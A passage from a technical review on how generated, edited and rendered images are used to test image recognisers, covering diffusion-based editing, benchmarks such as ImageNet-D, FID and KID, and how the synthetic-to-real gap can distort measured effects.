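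Balakrishnan and colleagues compared their results with those of the usual method, which sorts photographs into groups and compares error rates. An earlier study had used portraits of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa to test three commercial systems that classify gender, and had found the highest error rates for dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained ResNet-50s on two public face collections and tested them on a replica of the portrait set. When they used matched faces instead, they found that errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but they did not identify skin colour as a cause.

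Hair could account for the difference, because almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women wrong, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the women in one group and 10% in the other have short hair, the groups' error rates are 16.4% and 3.8%. The photographs correctly show that the classifier fails one group more often, but adding more long-haired women from that group to the training data would not address the cause.

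The absence of a skin-colour effect calls for some caution. StyleGAN2's training photographs overrepresented white faces, and Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the same bias in its output. Steering the generator towards darker skin only partly corrected this bias. If the darker-skinned faces it produced were less varied than real ones, the matched test could have missed failures that occur in photographs.

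### Diffusion models and their prompts

A diffusion model is not limited to faces. Its training adds random noise ε to a photograph x₀,

x_t = √a_t x₀ + √(1 − a_t) ε,

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t increases. The network learns to predict ε from the noisy image and a caption. As with the visual anagrams, the program makes a new image by removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. The first steps mostly settle the layout, and the last ones the fine detail.

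To make the image follow its caption more closely, the program usually predicts the noise twice, once with the caption c and once with an empty caption ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)], with w > 1.

The generated image depends on both the caption and the starting noise. Changing "a mug in a kitchen" to "a mug in a forest" while keeping the noise fixed may still produce a different mug at a different angle, so comparing the two images does not isolate the effect of the background.

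Editing methods try to keep the rest of the image the same. Prompt-to-prompt saves the network's attention maps, which record how words and image regions relate, and reuses them for part of the process when generating the image from the edited caption. To edit a real photograph, the program must first find starting noise that reproduces it. This search, called inversion, is inexact when w is large. Null-text inversion corrects the error by adjusting the vector for the empty caption at each denoising step until the program reproduces the photograph.

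Add-on networks such as ControlNet make a diffusion model follow a depth map, an edge map or a human pose as well as a text prompt. An experimenter could render the depth map of a tipped mug and have the diffusion model fill in the surface, kitchen and lighting. A depth map suits this experiment better than an edge map, because a white mug's edge map contains no stripes and may make the model less likely to add any.

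### Editing photographs automatically

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) combined several of these tools in *LANCE*. A captioning model describes a photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption, which can be the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture, such as a painting instead of a photograph. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption. The edited image keeps the original label, so the program discards caption changes that are too close in meaning to the label.

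The program also needs to check the edit itself, and it uses CLIP to do so. Let E_I and E_T be CLIP's vectors for images and text, x and x′ the two images, and c and c′ the two captions. The check is based on the cosine of the angle between the change in the image and the change in the caption,

cos(E_I(x′) − E_I(x), E_T(c′) − E_T(c)).

(The published formula subtracts this cosine from 1 and keeps images with high values. As written, it would keep the worst edits, so it is presumably a mistake.) The program also requires the edited image to match the new caption better than the old one.

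Prabhu and colleagues tested four recognisers on photographs from 15 ImageNet classes. As controls, they reconstructed the photographs without editing them and made edits by replacing a random word in the caption. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Recogniser | Photographs | Reconstructions | Random edits | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
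| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

They conclude from the reconstructions that image generation did not cause the loss of accuracy. But reconstruction is much gentler than editing. On FID, a measure of how much two sets of images differ in their feature statistics, the reconstructions scored 13.6 against the photographs, the random edits 51.6 and the LANCE edits 55.4. The random edits are therefore a better control for damage done by editing. They account for little of ResNet-50's loss but for 6.1 of CLIP's 8.0 points. (Random edits also change the content, so not all of that loss is damage.)

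Wrong labels may explain part of the rest. For example, one caption edit changed "typewriter" to "stapler" in a photograph labelled "space bar", which a stapler does not have. Fifteen people examined 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If each of the other 5% turned a correct answer into an error, accuracy would fall by 5 points, which is most of ResNet-50's loss of 5.8 points and more than ConvNeXt's entire loss of 4.2. This is an upper limit based on a small sample.

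The averages are also not fully paired, because a photograph with several surviving edits counts several times in the edited set but only once in the original set. Comparing each edited image with its own original, as the label-change rate does, would avoid this.

Individual edits can still suggest hypotheses. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not after an edit replaced the huskies with schnauzers, which suggests that it uses the breed as a cue. An experimenter could test this by changing the breed in many photographs and having people confirm that the sled was still visible.

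### When an edit changes something else

Some edits in LANCE are examples of entanglement, which Sarkar simulated with deliberately faulty generators. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", Stable Diffusion also changed the person's apparent gender and made the person muscular. When "people" became "athletes", it also changed the people's apparent race. If a recogniser's answer changed on such an image, the experimenter could not attribute the change to the occupation alone.

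CLIP's check may miss these errors. If CLIP's vector for "lifeguard" already leans towards muscular men, an edit that also changes gender will match the caption change better than one that doesn't. The 15 human judges rated whether all the changes in an image were relevant to the edit, and gave an average of 4.5 out of 5. They gave 3.7 for whether the requested change had been made, and only 3.3 for backgrounds, partly because the program sometimes altered the wrong region.

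When a generator ignores instructions, the recogniser being tested looks more robust than it is. If 30% of the requested backgrounds never appear and the true effect of a new background is 20 points, the measured effect will be about 14 points. Entanglement can bias the result in either direction, because the unwanted change may make the object harder or easier to recognise.

### Plates without food

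A generator may also follow the prompt correctly but draw a different kind of object from the one in the recogniser's training photographs. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled only 2% of the images correctly. The plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while those from Stable Diffusion were almost always empty, so the missing food, and not just the grass, may explain the low accuracy.

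To match ImageNet more closely, Vendrow and colleagues used a method called textual inversion. For each class, they kept the diffusion model fixed and learned a new "word", a vector v that minimises

E[‖ε − ε(x_t, "a photo of a v")‖²]

over ImageNet photographs of that class. The learned word captures what the class looks like in ImageNet, including details that the ordinary name leaves out. They could then put it in a prompt such as "a photo of a v in the grass".

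With the learned word for "plate", accuracy was 90% on ordinary plates and 75% on plates in the grass. When Vendrow and colleagues asked for empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. The missing food had therefore caused most of the apparent effect of the grass. The researchers also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and report that the photographs confirmed this explanation. The missing food, like the missing coffee in the rendered mug, was an unintended change.

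Vendrow and colleagues also filtered their images with CLIP. They counted an image as containing the object only if it scored above the 20th percentile of real ImageNet photographs of its class. About 80% of real photographs would pass this test, but 92.6% of the images generated without any special background passed. As measured by CLIP, the generated objects were more typical of their classes than the real ones, so an experiment that uses them may miss failures on unusual examples.

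Fewer images passed the CLIP filter when the prompt asked for a particular setting, such as beaches (62.9%) or water (60.1%). Vendrow and colleagues left out any class with fewer than five surviving images. The filter removes many bad images, but it probably also removes some good images of difficult combinations of object and setting. If CLIP and the recogniser under test tend to fail on the same images, the filter hides some of the failures the experiment is meant to find.

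### A test set made of failures

To build *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) paired each of 113 objects with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, which gives nearly 62,000 combinations. They turned each combination into a prompt, such as "a backpack in the wheat field", generated images from the prompts with Stable Diffusion, and labelled each image with the object in its prompt. They kept only images that four recognisers had all misclassified, and had people check these. The final set contains 4,835 images.

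Other recognisers did much worse on the filtered images than on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-101 scored 12.6%, compared with 67.7% on the photographs, and CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 21.9%, compared with 68.0%. Before the filtering, however, the unusual combinations were mostly easy, at least for CLIP. The larger CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled between 93.8% and 95.8% of the generated images correctly, depending on whether the background, texture or material varied, well above its 74.6% on ImageNet photographs.

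A simple model shows how selection alone can produce such low scores. Suppose that 95% of the images are easy, and every recogniser gets each of them right with probability 0.99. The other 5% are hard, and every recogniser gets each of those right with probability 0.2. All four recognisers fail on an easy image with probability 0.01⁴, which is almost zero, and on a hard image with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The images that all four get wrong therefore make up about 2% of the pool, and almost all of them are hard, so an equally good fifth recogniser scores 20% on them. If the experimenter instead kept only images that one recogniser got right, the fifth would score 98%. Neither figure estimates accuracy on the original pool, which is about 95%.

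Zhang and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence that selection explains much of the drop. They applied the same procedure to ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping those that all four recognisers misclassified.

| Recogniser | All ImageNet photographs | Selected photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

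All three recognisers did worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that failures on generated images carry over to new recognisers about as well as failures on photographs do. That is fair, and it makes ImageNet-D useful for finding shared weaknesses. But CLIP's 46-point drop is not evidence that strange backgrounds and materials are especially harmful, because selection produced an even larger drop without them.

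The images are also unpaired. The bench in a swimming pool and the bench in a park are different benches seen from different angles, so a model's failure on the pool image does not show that the pool caused it.

Selecting failures also selects images that the generator got wrong. If 1% of the original images did not contain the requested object, nearly all of those would count as failures by the four recognisers. In the simple model above, they would make up about a third of the selected images, so the human check was essential. Up to ten workers judged each sampled image, with repeated and deliberately wrong examples included to catch careless answers, and their agreement was 91%.

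However, the workers saw the correct label and answered whether they could recognise that object, or whether the thing shown could serve as one. It is much easier to agree that an odd object is a ladle than to name it without help. The check shows that the labels were defensible, but not that people would have scored 91% on the recognisers' task.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 further on generated images that the four recognisers had classified correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%, while training on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, the network reached 26.1% with the generated images and 24.8% with the extra photographs. The large gain on ImageNet-D may come from learning unusual combinations, but the small advantage on ObjectNet suggests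 that the network also learned what Stable Diffusion's images look like.

### Recognisers and generators with common parts

CLIP's very high score on the unfiltered images may partly reflect CLIP's role in selecting the generator's training data. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a collection of web images filtered with CLIP to remove those that did not match their captions, so it learned mainly from images that CLIP could already match to words. Testing a recogniser unrelated to CLIP on the same unfiltered images would show how much this raised CLIP's score.

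The results for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, have a related problem. LLaVA processes images with CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the four networks used to select the images, yet Zhang and colleagues treat LLaVA as a new model that played no part in the selection. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also chose between only two labels, the right one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked as most likely. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than chance on a question built around the errors of its own image network. That score cannot be compared directly with ResNet-101's 12.6%.

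The learned words in *Dataset Interfaces* create a different link between the generated images and the recognisers. Vendrow and colleagues learned them from ImageNet's training photographs, which had also trained the recognisers. They did this deliberately, to generate plates like those in ImageNet. The 90% accuracy on ordinary generated plates may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on plates in someone's kitchen.

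### Checking 1,600 edited animals

A more recent benchmark relied on human checks of every edit. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) wanted animal pictures in which body shape, surface texture and markings varied independently, such as a rabbit with snake scales and tiger stripes. The title refers to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a stranger who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and cannot tell which aspect of the scene the word describes.

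They began with 64 base images, showing eight kinds of animal in eight combinations of background, viewpoint and posture. They also made 100 close-ups of animal surfaces, which combined five textures, four colours and five patterns. An image-editing model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, then replaced the surface of each base animal with a sample from a close-up. One image for each combination of animal, setting, texture and pattern gives

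8 × 8 × 5 × 5 = 1,600 images.

The editing model was shown a patch of the new texture or pattern instead of being told its name. The word "elephant", for example, might have led the model to add large ears along with the skin. Using a patch avoids one source of the shape leakage that complicated the cue-conflict pictures.

Four people compared each generated image with its base image and close-up. They accepted it only if all four agreed that the animal's shape, pose and background were preserved, the new texture and pattern matched the close-up, and the surface looked natural over the whole body. After regenerating and rechecking some of the images, Ogata and colleagues had 1,103 usable ones, or 69% of the planned set.

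The missing 31% reflects the judges' errors as well as the editor's failures. If each judge independently accepted a perfect image 95% of the time, all four would accept it only 81% of the time. Such strict rules are still appropriate when a wrong edit could change the conclusion. A more serious problem is that the accepted set may be unbalanced even though the planned set was balanced. If the editor added scales to cats more successfully than to pigs, shape and texture would again be correlated in the accepted images. Reporting the acceptance rate for each combination of shape and texture would reveal this.

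Ogata and colleagues used the images to test whether a recogniser can identify which attribute defines a new concept. Given one example of the concept and a few counterexamples, it must classify new images. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.904 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.886, where 0.5 is chance. Both did best when the concept was a shape and worst when it was a pattern. DINOv2's feature vectors, compared only by similarity, scored 0.746 for shape but 0.530 for texture and 0.547 for pattern. These results look like a bias towards shape, although the body is also easier to notice in these pictures than the markings on it.

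Google made both the editing model and Gemini 4 Argon, so the two may share training data. Any resulting advantage over GPT-6.1 Terra appears small. The confidence intervals for the two recognisers' scores overlap, and GPT-6.1 Terra scored slightly higher on photographs of newly described species, at 0.862 to Gemini 4 Argon's 0.852.

### Viewpoint control with a rendered look

It is hard to turn an object by exactly 40° with a text prompt or image editing. Developers therefore train diffusion models to follow control signals such as camera angles or surface maps. Photographs rarely come with this information but renderings do, so developers usually take a model trained on photographs and train it further on renderings of 3D assets. Sobol, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found in *Realiz3D* that the model then learns to produce a rendered look whenever it receives a control signal, because every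 image with a control signal in the further training is a rendering.

This could mislead an experimenter who compares an ordinary generated image of an upright mug with one generated at a specified angle, because the second differs in viewpoint and also looks more artificial. Using the control signal for both images would remove much of the difference in how artificial they look, but not all of it if some angles look more artificial than others.

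Sobol and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the model a separate switch for "real" and "synthetic". They first trained only the switch, using both kinds of image without control signals. They then trained the model to follow the signals, using renderings with the switch set to "synthetic", while still including realistic images without signals. A user can then set the switch to "real" and still specify the geometry. The early layers of the network mostly determine structure and the later ones appearance, so the method gives renderings more influence over the early layers and realistic images more influence over the later ones.

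The researchers tested the model on 40 objects, each from four viewpoints. Its FID against real photographs was 200, an improvement on the 218 from training on renderings alone. Consistency between the views fell from 25.8 to 24.8 decibels, or about 25% more squared error. A simpler version of the method came slightly closer to photographs, with an FID of 198, but its consistency was only 24.0 decibels. They attribute part of the drop in consistency to fine detail, which is harder to match across views.

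Sobol and colleagues generated the "real" training images with the original diffusion model rather than using photographs, so the switch restores the look of that model's output, including any peculiarities. They designed the system to create 3D content, not to test recognisers. An experimenter who used it for testing would have to check that each image shows the requested angle and still shows the same object, because details such as the shape of a mug's handle could change as the camera moves.

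## How generated images differ from real ones, and when the difference matters

A generated picture of a mug can differ from a photograph because its edges are too sharp, its glaze reflects light wrongly, the mug holds no coffee, the scene looks professionally lit, or the object isn't a mug. All of these differences contribute to the domain gap. But if a test measures how tipping the mug affects a model's performance, they distort the result only if they hurt performance more in one pose than in the other.

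### Edges, materials and light

The simplest differences are in low-level statistics such as contrast, blur and noise. Peng and Saenko (2016), in *Combining Texture and Shape Cues for Object Recognition With Minimal Supervision*, point out that an object rendered on a white background tends to have a higher-contrast outline than an object in a photograph. They illustrate this with a sketch rather than measured pixel values, but they did test whether correcting it helps. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained AlexNet on about 833,000 renderings, and it correctly classified 28.3% of nearly 15,000 objects cropped from Pascal VOC 2007 photographs. Slightly blurring the renderings before training raised accuracy to 29.9%, and also adding noise raised it to 31.7%. Training on photographs from a web search instead gave 36.7%, so the two simple corrections closed about 40% of the difference.

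The corrections did not help every class. With blur and noise, accuracy on potted plants rose from 31% to 53%, but accuracy on bottles fell from 60% to 53%. So even a difference as basic as edge contrast can matter more for one object than for another.

Errors in materials and lighting also depend on the object. A steel hammer's appearance depends largely on what it reflects, while a matt plastic bowl looks much the same anywhere. When Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt some rendered scenes in a real room, the results carried over less reliably for metallic objects such as the hammer and drill than for the bowl and mug. They suggest that modelling materials more precisely might help, but say this needs a larger study. Such errors can also change with the object's pose, as with the highlights painted onto a scanned mug, which turn with it.

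### Content, style and labels

A generator can draw every object well and still produce an unrepresentative set of images. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, used Stable Diffusion to generate 1,250 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier scored 98.5% on the remaining generated images but only 23.0% on ImageNet photographs. A classifier trained on photographs lost much less accuracy when tested on the other kind of image, scoring 80.8% on photographs and 68.5% on generated images. This difference suggests that the generated images covered only part of the variety in the photographs.

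Marwood and colleagues measured variety by how far the CLIP vectors of a class's images spread around their average. With the default settings and some faulty prompts corrected, the spread was about 41% of ImageNet's. They then reduced the guidance weight w, which controls how strongly the program exaggerates the caption's influence, from 7.5 to 2.5. The spread rose to 69% of ImageNet's, and the accuracy on photographs of a classifier trained on the generated images rose from 26.3% to 43.4%. But a classifier trained on photographs did worse on the new images, falling from 72.2% to 59.2%. A high score on generated images therefore doesn't prove that they resemble photographs, because they may just be unusually typical examples of their class.

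The default guidance weight also affects photographic style. Marwood and colleagues describe the resulting images as very well lit, highly saturated and professionally composed, unlike most of ImageNet. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, measured a similar shift in newer generators. They had a language model describe 428 test photographs, then gave each description to four image generators, including Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. This produced 1,712 pairs of real and generated images.

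For each of 168 photographic properties, the researchers took CLIP's vectors for two opposite phrases, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail", and scored every image by how far its vector lay along the direction from one phrase to the other. They divided the average change within pairs by the standard deviation of the changes. The generated images had cleaner framing (+0.83) and rendered low light more cleanly (+0.90), and they looked less like documentary photographs (−0.69) or instant film (−0.71). If the changes follow a bell curve, a value of 0.83 means about 80% of the pairs shifted towards cleaner framing.

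Willi and colleagues summarise this as a more polished, "camera-ideal" look. But the scores come from CLIP, not people, and some are hard to interpret. The largest shift they report (+1.03) is towards a background streaked by a panning camera, which is not an obvious feature of polished photographs.

Sometimes a generated image doesn't match its label. Given ImageNet's label "drake", Stable Diffusion drew the performer Drake instead of a male duck. Marwood and colleagues reviewed the 300 classes on which a classifier trained on photographs did worst, and clarified the prompts for 105 where they judged ambiguity to be the only problem. This raised the classifier's accuracy over all 1,000 classes from 68.5% to 72.2%. Since the images of the other 895 classes stayed the same, accuracy on the 105 classes must have risen by about 3.7/0.105 ≈ 35 percentage points on average. Before the correction,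 an experimenter could easily have blamed the classifier for errors caused by ambiguous prompts.

### Bananas and bowls

The sources of the gap vary from object to object, so an average can be very misleading. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on eight 3DB objects, rendered in easy poses on a white background, and on ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

| Object | Rendered | ImageNet photographs | Difference (points) |
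|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% | +14.8 |
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% | +34.0 |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% | −66.5 |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% | +23.3 |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% | +13.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% | +11.6 |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% | +24.0 |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% | −28.6 |

The averages are close, at 69.0% for the renderings and 65.8% for the photographs, but the typical object differs by 27 points in one direction or the other. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class. The hammer's 11.6-point difference, for example, is less than two standard errors.

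The positive differences are probably due to easy content, since a lemon alone on a white background is easier to recognise than one crowded among other fruit. The result for the bowl must have another cause, which the table does not show.

### FID and KID

The most common measures of the gap compare whole sets of images. Both FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) and KID (Kernel Inception Distance) begin by computing a feature vector for every image with an Inception network trained on ImageNet. FID then summarises the photographs' vectors by their mean μ_r and covariance matrix Σ_r, does the same for the generated images with μ_g and Σ_g, and calculates

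FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) introduced KID, which compares images pair by pair. It measures the similarity of two feature vectors of length d by k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³. For m photographs x_i and n generated images y_j,

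KID = Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j)/(m(m − 1)) + Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j)/(n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)/(mn).

KID is large if images resemble others from their own set more than they resemble images from the other set. The KID estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average even for small samples. FID has no unbiased estimator, so researchers should not compare FIDs from samples of different sizes.

FID and KID can both miss a large difference. Suppose a feature is 0 in half of the photographs and 10 in the other half, so its mean and standard deviation are both 5. If the feature follows a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation in the generated images, FID is 0, although many generated images have values near 5 that no photograph has. KID is also 0, apart from sampling error, because its cubic formula compares only averages of products of up to three features, which are the same for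 both sets here. Replacing the cubic formula with a Gaussian one solves this particular problem, because the distance is then zero only if the two feature distributions are identical (*M3-Score*, 2026).

The choice of features is harder to fix. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 metrics with human judgements and found that FID did not reflect how realistic people found the images from diffusion models. They recommend using features from DINOv2 instead of Inception, which should bring the measure closer to human judgement. But the recogniser under test may respond to differences that people overlook, so computing the distance in the recogniser's own features would be a more direct way to study how the images affect it.

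### Night and rain on a building site

In *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision*, Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made 34,199 edited images by changing the weather, lighting or apparent distance in 3,109 photographs of building sites. They used FID and KID to check whether the edits brought the images closer to real photographs taken in the same conditions. For night, FID fell from 282.2 for the unedited photographs to 191.4 for the edited images, and KID fell from 0.304 to 0.191. The real night photographs came from ACDC, a collection of driving scenes, so much of the remaining distance may be due to the difference between streets and building sites.

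The heavy rain edit was less successful. FID rose against two of the three reference collections and fell slightly against the third, from 244.3 to 235.8. KID rose against all three, so the two measures give conflicting results on whether the edit helped for the third collection.

Duong and colleagues also kept a scene only if eight of its edited versions, including fog, snow and night, each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the original in DINOv3's features. This filter protects the content of the scene but favours edits that change the features very little. A recogniser with similar features may therefore look more robust to fog on this dataset than it would in real fog. Duong and colleagues recommend using the dataset alongside real photographs taken in bad conditions, not in place of them.

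### A classifier and a guarantee

A more direct test is to train a classifier to separate generated images from photographs. If the best possible classifier does no better than guessing, there is no gap. Willi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP features and a convolutional network on the images themselves. On new images from the same generators, the linear classifier reached an average precision of 0.92 and the network reached 0.98, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. On an older collection of mostly GAN images, the CLIP classifier's average precision was only 0.42. It had learned to recognize images from particular generators, so a classifier's failure to separate generated images from photographs is weak evidence that they are alike.

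A classifier's success at telling generated images from photographs is just as hard to interpret, because the classifier may rely on faint traces of the generation process that don't affect the recogniser. Willi and colleagues partly addressed this by training another classifier only on the 168 scores for photographic properties. It ranked a random generated image above a random photograph 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the classifier trained on the full CLIP features. Visible style therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what the CLIP classifier could use.

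In theory, the distance between two sets of images limits how much a recogniser's error can differ between them. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known results of this kind in 2006 and 2010. For a recogniser that has finished training, the version in Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, reduces to

error on photographs ≤ error on generated images + label disagreement + d_TV.

The label disagreement is how often the same image would have different correct labels in the two domains. The total variation distance d_TV, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of images under the two domains. If a classifier separates equal numbers of generated and real images with 90% accuracy, d_TV is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. For a recogniser with 25% error on renderings, the upper bound on its error on photographs is then at least 105%, which is uninformative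 because error cannot exceed 100%.

The 2010 paper also gives a less conservative version of the bound. It replaces d_TV with a distance that counts only differences relevant to a given family of classifiers, measured by how much more often two of them can disagree in one domain than in the other. It also adds the combined error of the single classifier that does best across both domains, which nobody can measure without labelled photographs. Even this distance can be large for a family as flexible as deep networks. Like the other measures, the bound applies to a whole set of images, while the experimenter wants to know how accuracy changes from one pose to another.

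### When the gap changes the effect

Let g(z) be the recogniser's accuracy on generated images of scene z minus its accuracy on photographs of the same scene. If the experimenter changes z to z′, then

effect in generated images − effect in photographs = g(z′) − g(z).

The error in the measured effect therefore depends on how much the gap changes, not on how large it is. This is an interaction like the one between pose and background described earlier, except that one of the two factors is whether the image is real.

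Suppose rotating an object lowers a recogniser's accuracy on photographs from 90% to 50%. The table compares this result with those for two possible sets of renderings.

| Images | Upright | Rotated | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% | 50% | 40 | 2.20 |
| Renderings with a steady gap | 75% | 35% | 40 | 1.72 |
| Renderings with a growing gap | 75% | 10% | 65 | 3.30 |

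With the steady gap, the renderings lower the recogniser's score by 15 points in both poses, so the experimenter still measures the 40-point effect correctly. With the growing gap, they lower it by 15 points when the object is upright and 40 when it is rotated, perhaps because rotation exposes a badly modelled underside, and the experimenter overstates the effect by 25 points. Both sets of renderings give the same score in the upright pose, so checking only the plain default scene would not distinguish them.

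A single FID across all poses could also miss the difference. Computing the distance separately for upright and rotated objects would be more informative, much as *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) computes a separate distance for each class when auditing generative models. But separate distances would still only show where the images differ more, not whether the difference affects the recogniser.

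The gap between photographs and renderings is steady in percentage points but not in log-odds. The log-odds of accuracy p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 at 90% and 0 at 50%. Rotation lowers the log-odds by 2.20 in photographs but only by 1.72 in the renderings, so the renderings understate the effect by about a fifth. To match the photographs' drop in log-odds, rendered accuracy would have to fall from 75% to 25%. If the effects of rotation and rendering multiplied instead, as in the rule that Abbas and Deny found for rotation and size, it would have to fall to about 42%.

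So whether the gap changes the effect depends partly on how the experimenter measures it. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many more mugs a robot will miss. Log-odds are often better for comparing recognisers that start from different accuracies, because a fall from 99% to 95% means five times as many errors, while a fall from 54% to 50% hardly changes the number of errors.

Changes in accuracy are hard to interpret on either scale when the starting accuracy is very low or very high. The rendered mug in 3DB starts at 13.4% accuracy, so no change of pose can lower it by 40 points. The rendered lemon starts at 100% and may be so easy to recognize that a moderate rotation causes no visible drop in accuracy, even if the same rotation would cause errors on photographs of lemons.

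### Which conclusions survive

How much interaction is acceptable in an experiment depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. The hypothetical results below show how many points of accuracy recognisers A and B lose with rotation and with a new background.

| Change | A, photographs | A, renderings | B, photographs | B, renderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 40 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| New background | 30 | 50 | 25 | 30 |

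The claim that an effect exists is the hardest to overturn. Both changes harm both recognisers in photographs as well as in renderings, although every number differs between the two. A loses 45 points to rotation in renderings. That loss would be entirely spurious only if the gap between renderings and photographs grew by 45 points when the object turned.

Measuring the size of an effect requires much closer agreement between rendered and real images than detecting it does. The renderings are off by 5 points for A's rotation and by 20 for its background. A 20-point error is acceptable for finding out whether backgrounds are a problem, but it is too large for estimating a failure rate.

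Renderings can put two effects in the wrong order even if the estimate of each is fairly close. In photographs, rotation harms model A more than a new background does, but in renderings the new background harms it more. This can happen whenever the two effects are similar in size and the gap between renderings and photographs distorts them by different amounts. An experimenter who used the renderings to decide what to fix first would start with the wrong factor.

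Comparing recognisers on renderings has the same weakness. Recogniser A is less sensitive to rotation than recogniser B in photographs (40 points against 50) but more sensitive in renderings (45 against 40). The gap between renderings and photographs may well differ between recognisers, since one may have learned from web images that include drawings and computer graphics and the other only from photographs.

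### Realism, variety and adaptation

Making generated images more realistic helps a test only if it improves the parts of the image that make the gap change. In an experiment on tipping a mug, for example, a better model of the mug's interior matters, but a more detailed table may not.

Domain randomisation means varying textures, lights, backgrounds and other nuisance factors widely and at random, rather than aiming for perfect realism, so that a recogniser trained on the images cannot rely on any particular rendered look. Ideally, photographs then fall within the range of variation that it has learned to ignore. In *SynGallery*, Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues (2026) applied this method to recognising paintings. They hung catalogue images of 4,898 paintings in randomly furnished virtual galleries, rendered each from five angles, and trained a ResNet-18 on the results. They then tested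 whether the network could match 148 photographs by museum visitors to the right paintings.

Bartkowiak and colleagues' network scored 74.38 on their main measure, a form of average precision, when trained on renderings from all five views, and 68.55 when trained on only the frontal view. A network trained on the museum's studio photographs scored 67.18. Randomising the gallery made little difference, since a fixed scene with the same five views scored 73.78. They conclude that varied viewpoints matter more than scene detail or photorealism. The renderings also formed a separate cluster in DINOv3's features and were no closer to the visitors' photographs than the studio images were, which is further evidence that generated images can be useful despite a large gap from real ones.

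The comparison of views is flawed because the frontal set also had only a fifth as many images as the full set. Three views did almost as well as five (74.31) with three fifths of the images, so the number of images does not seem critical at that level. Still, a mixed set of 4,898 images from all five angles would have been a fairer control. The test is also small. The frontal set led to eight fewer correct matches than the full set, and fixing the scene led to only one fewer.

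Bartkowiak and colleagues also tried to imitate phone photographs by adding compression, noise, lower resolution and motion blur during training. Each of these lowered the score, and together they lowered it by 3.8 points. They also moved the renderings further from the visitors' photographs in DINOv3's features. Peng and Saenko found the opposite with blur and noise. A likely reason is that telling paintings apart depends on brushwork and other fine detail, which isn't needed to tell a bus from a sofa.

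These results concern training, where the aim is high accuracy on photographs. In a test, the experimenter can instead render the upright and tipped mugs with many random materials and lights, and check whether the effect of tipping stays about the same. If it does, no single material or light is responsible for the effect. This check would still not reveal a fault common to all the renderings, such as a missing drink.

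Domain adaptation changes the recogniser instead of the images. A common method trains it on labelled renderings and unlabelled photographs together, and penalises the distance between their feature distributions. That distance is one of the terms in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Adaptation can be a good way to build a recogniser from generated data, but it is much less useful for testing an existing one, because it may alter the sensitivity to pose or texture that the experimenter wants to measure.

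## Checking synthetic findings against photographs and physical objects

Building the scene and photographing it is the most direct way to check whether a recogniser's failure on a rendering also occurs on a photograph. This takes much longer than rendering, so some researchers have instead rendered copies of existing photographs or looked for similar weaknesses in photographs of other objects.

### Rebuilding renderings in a real room

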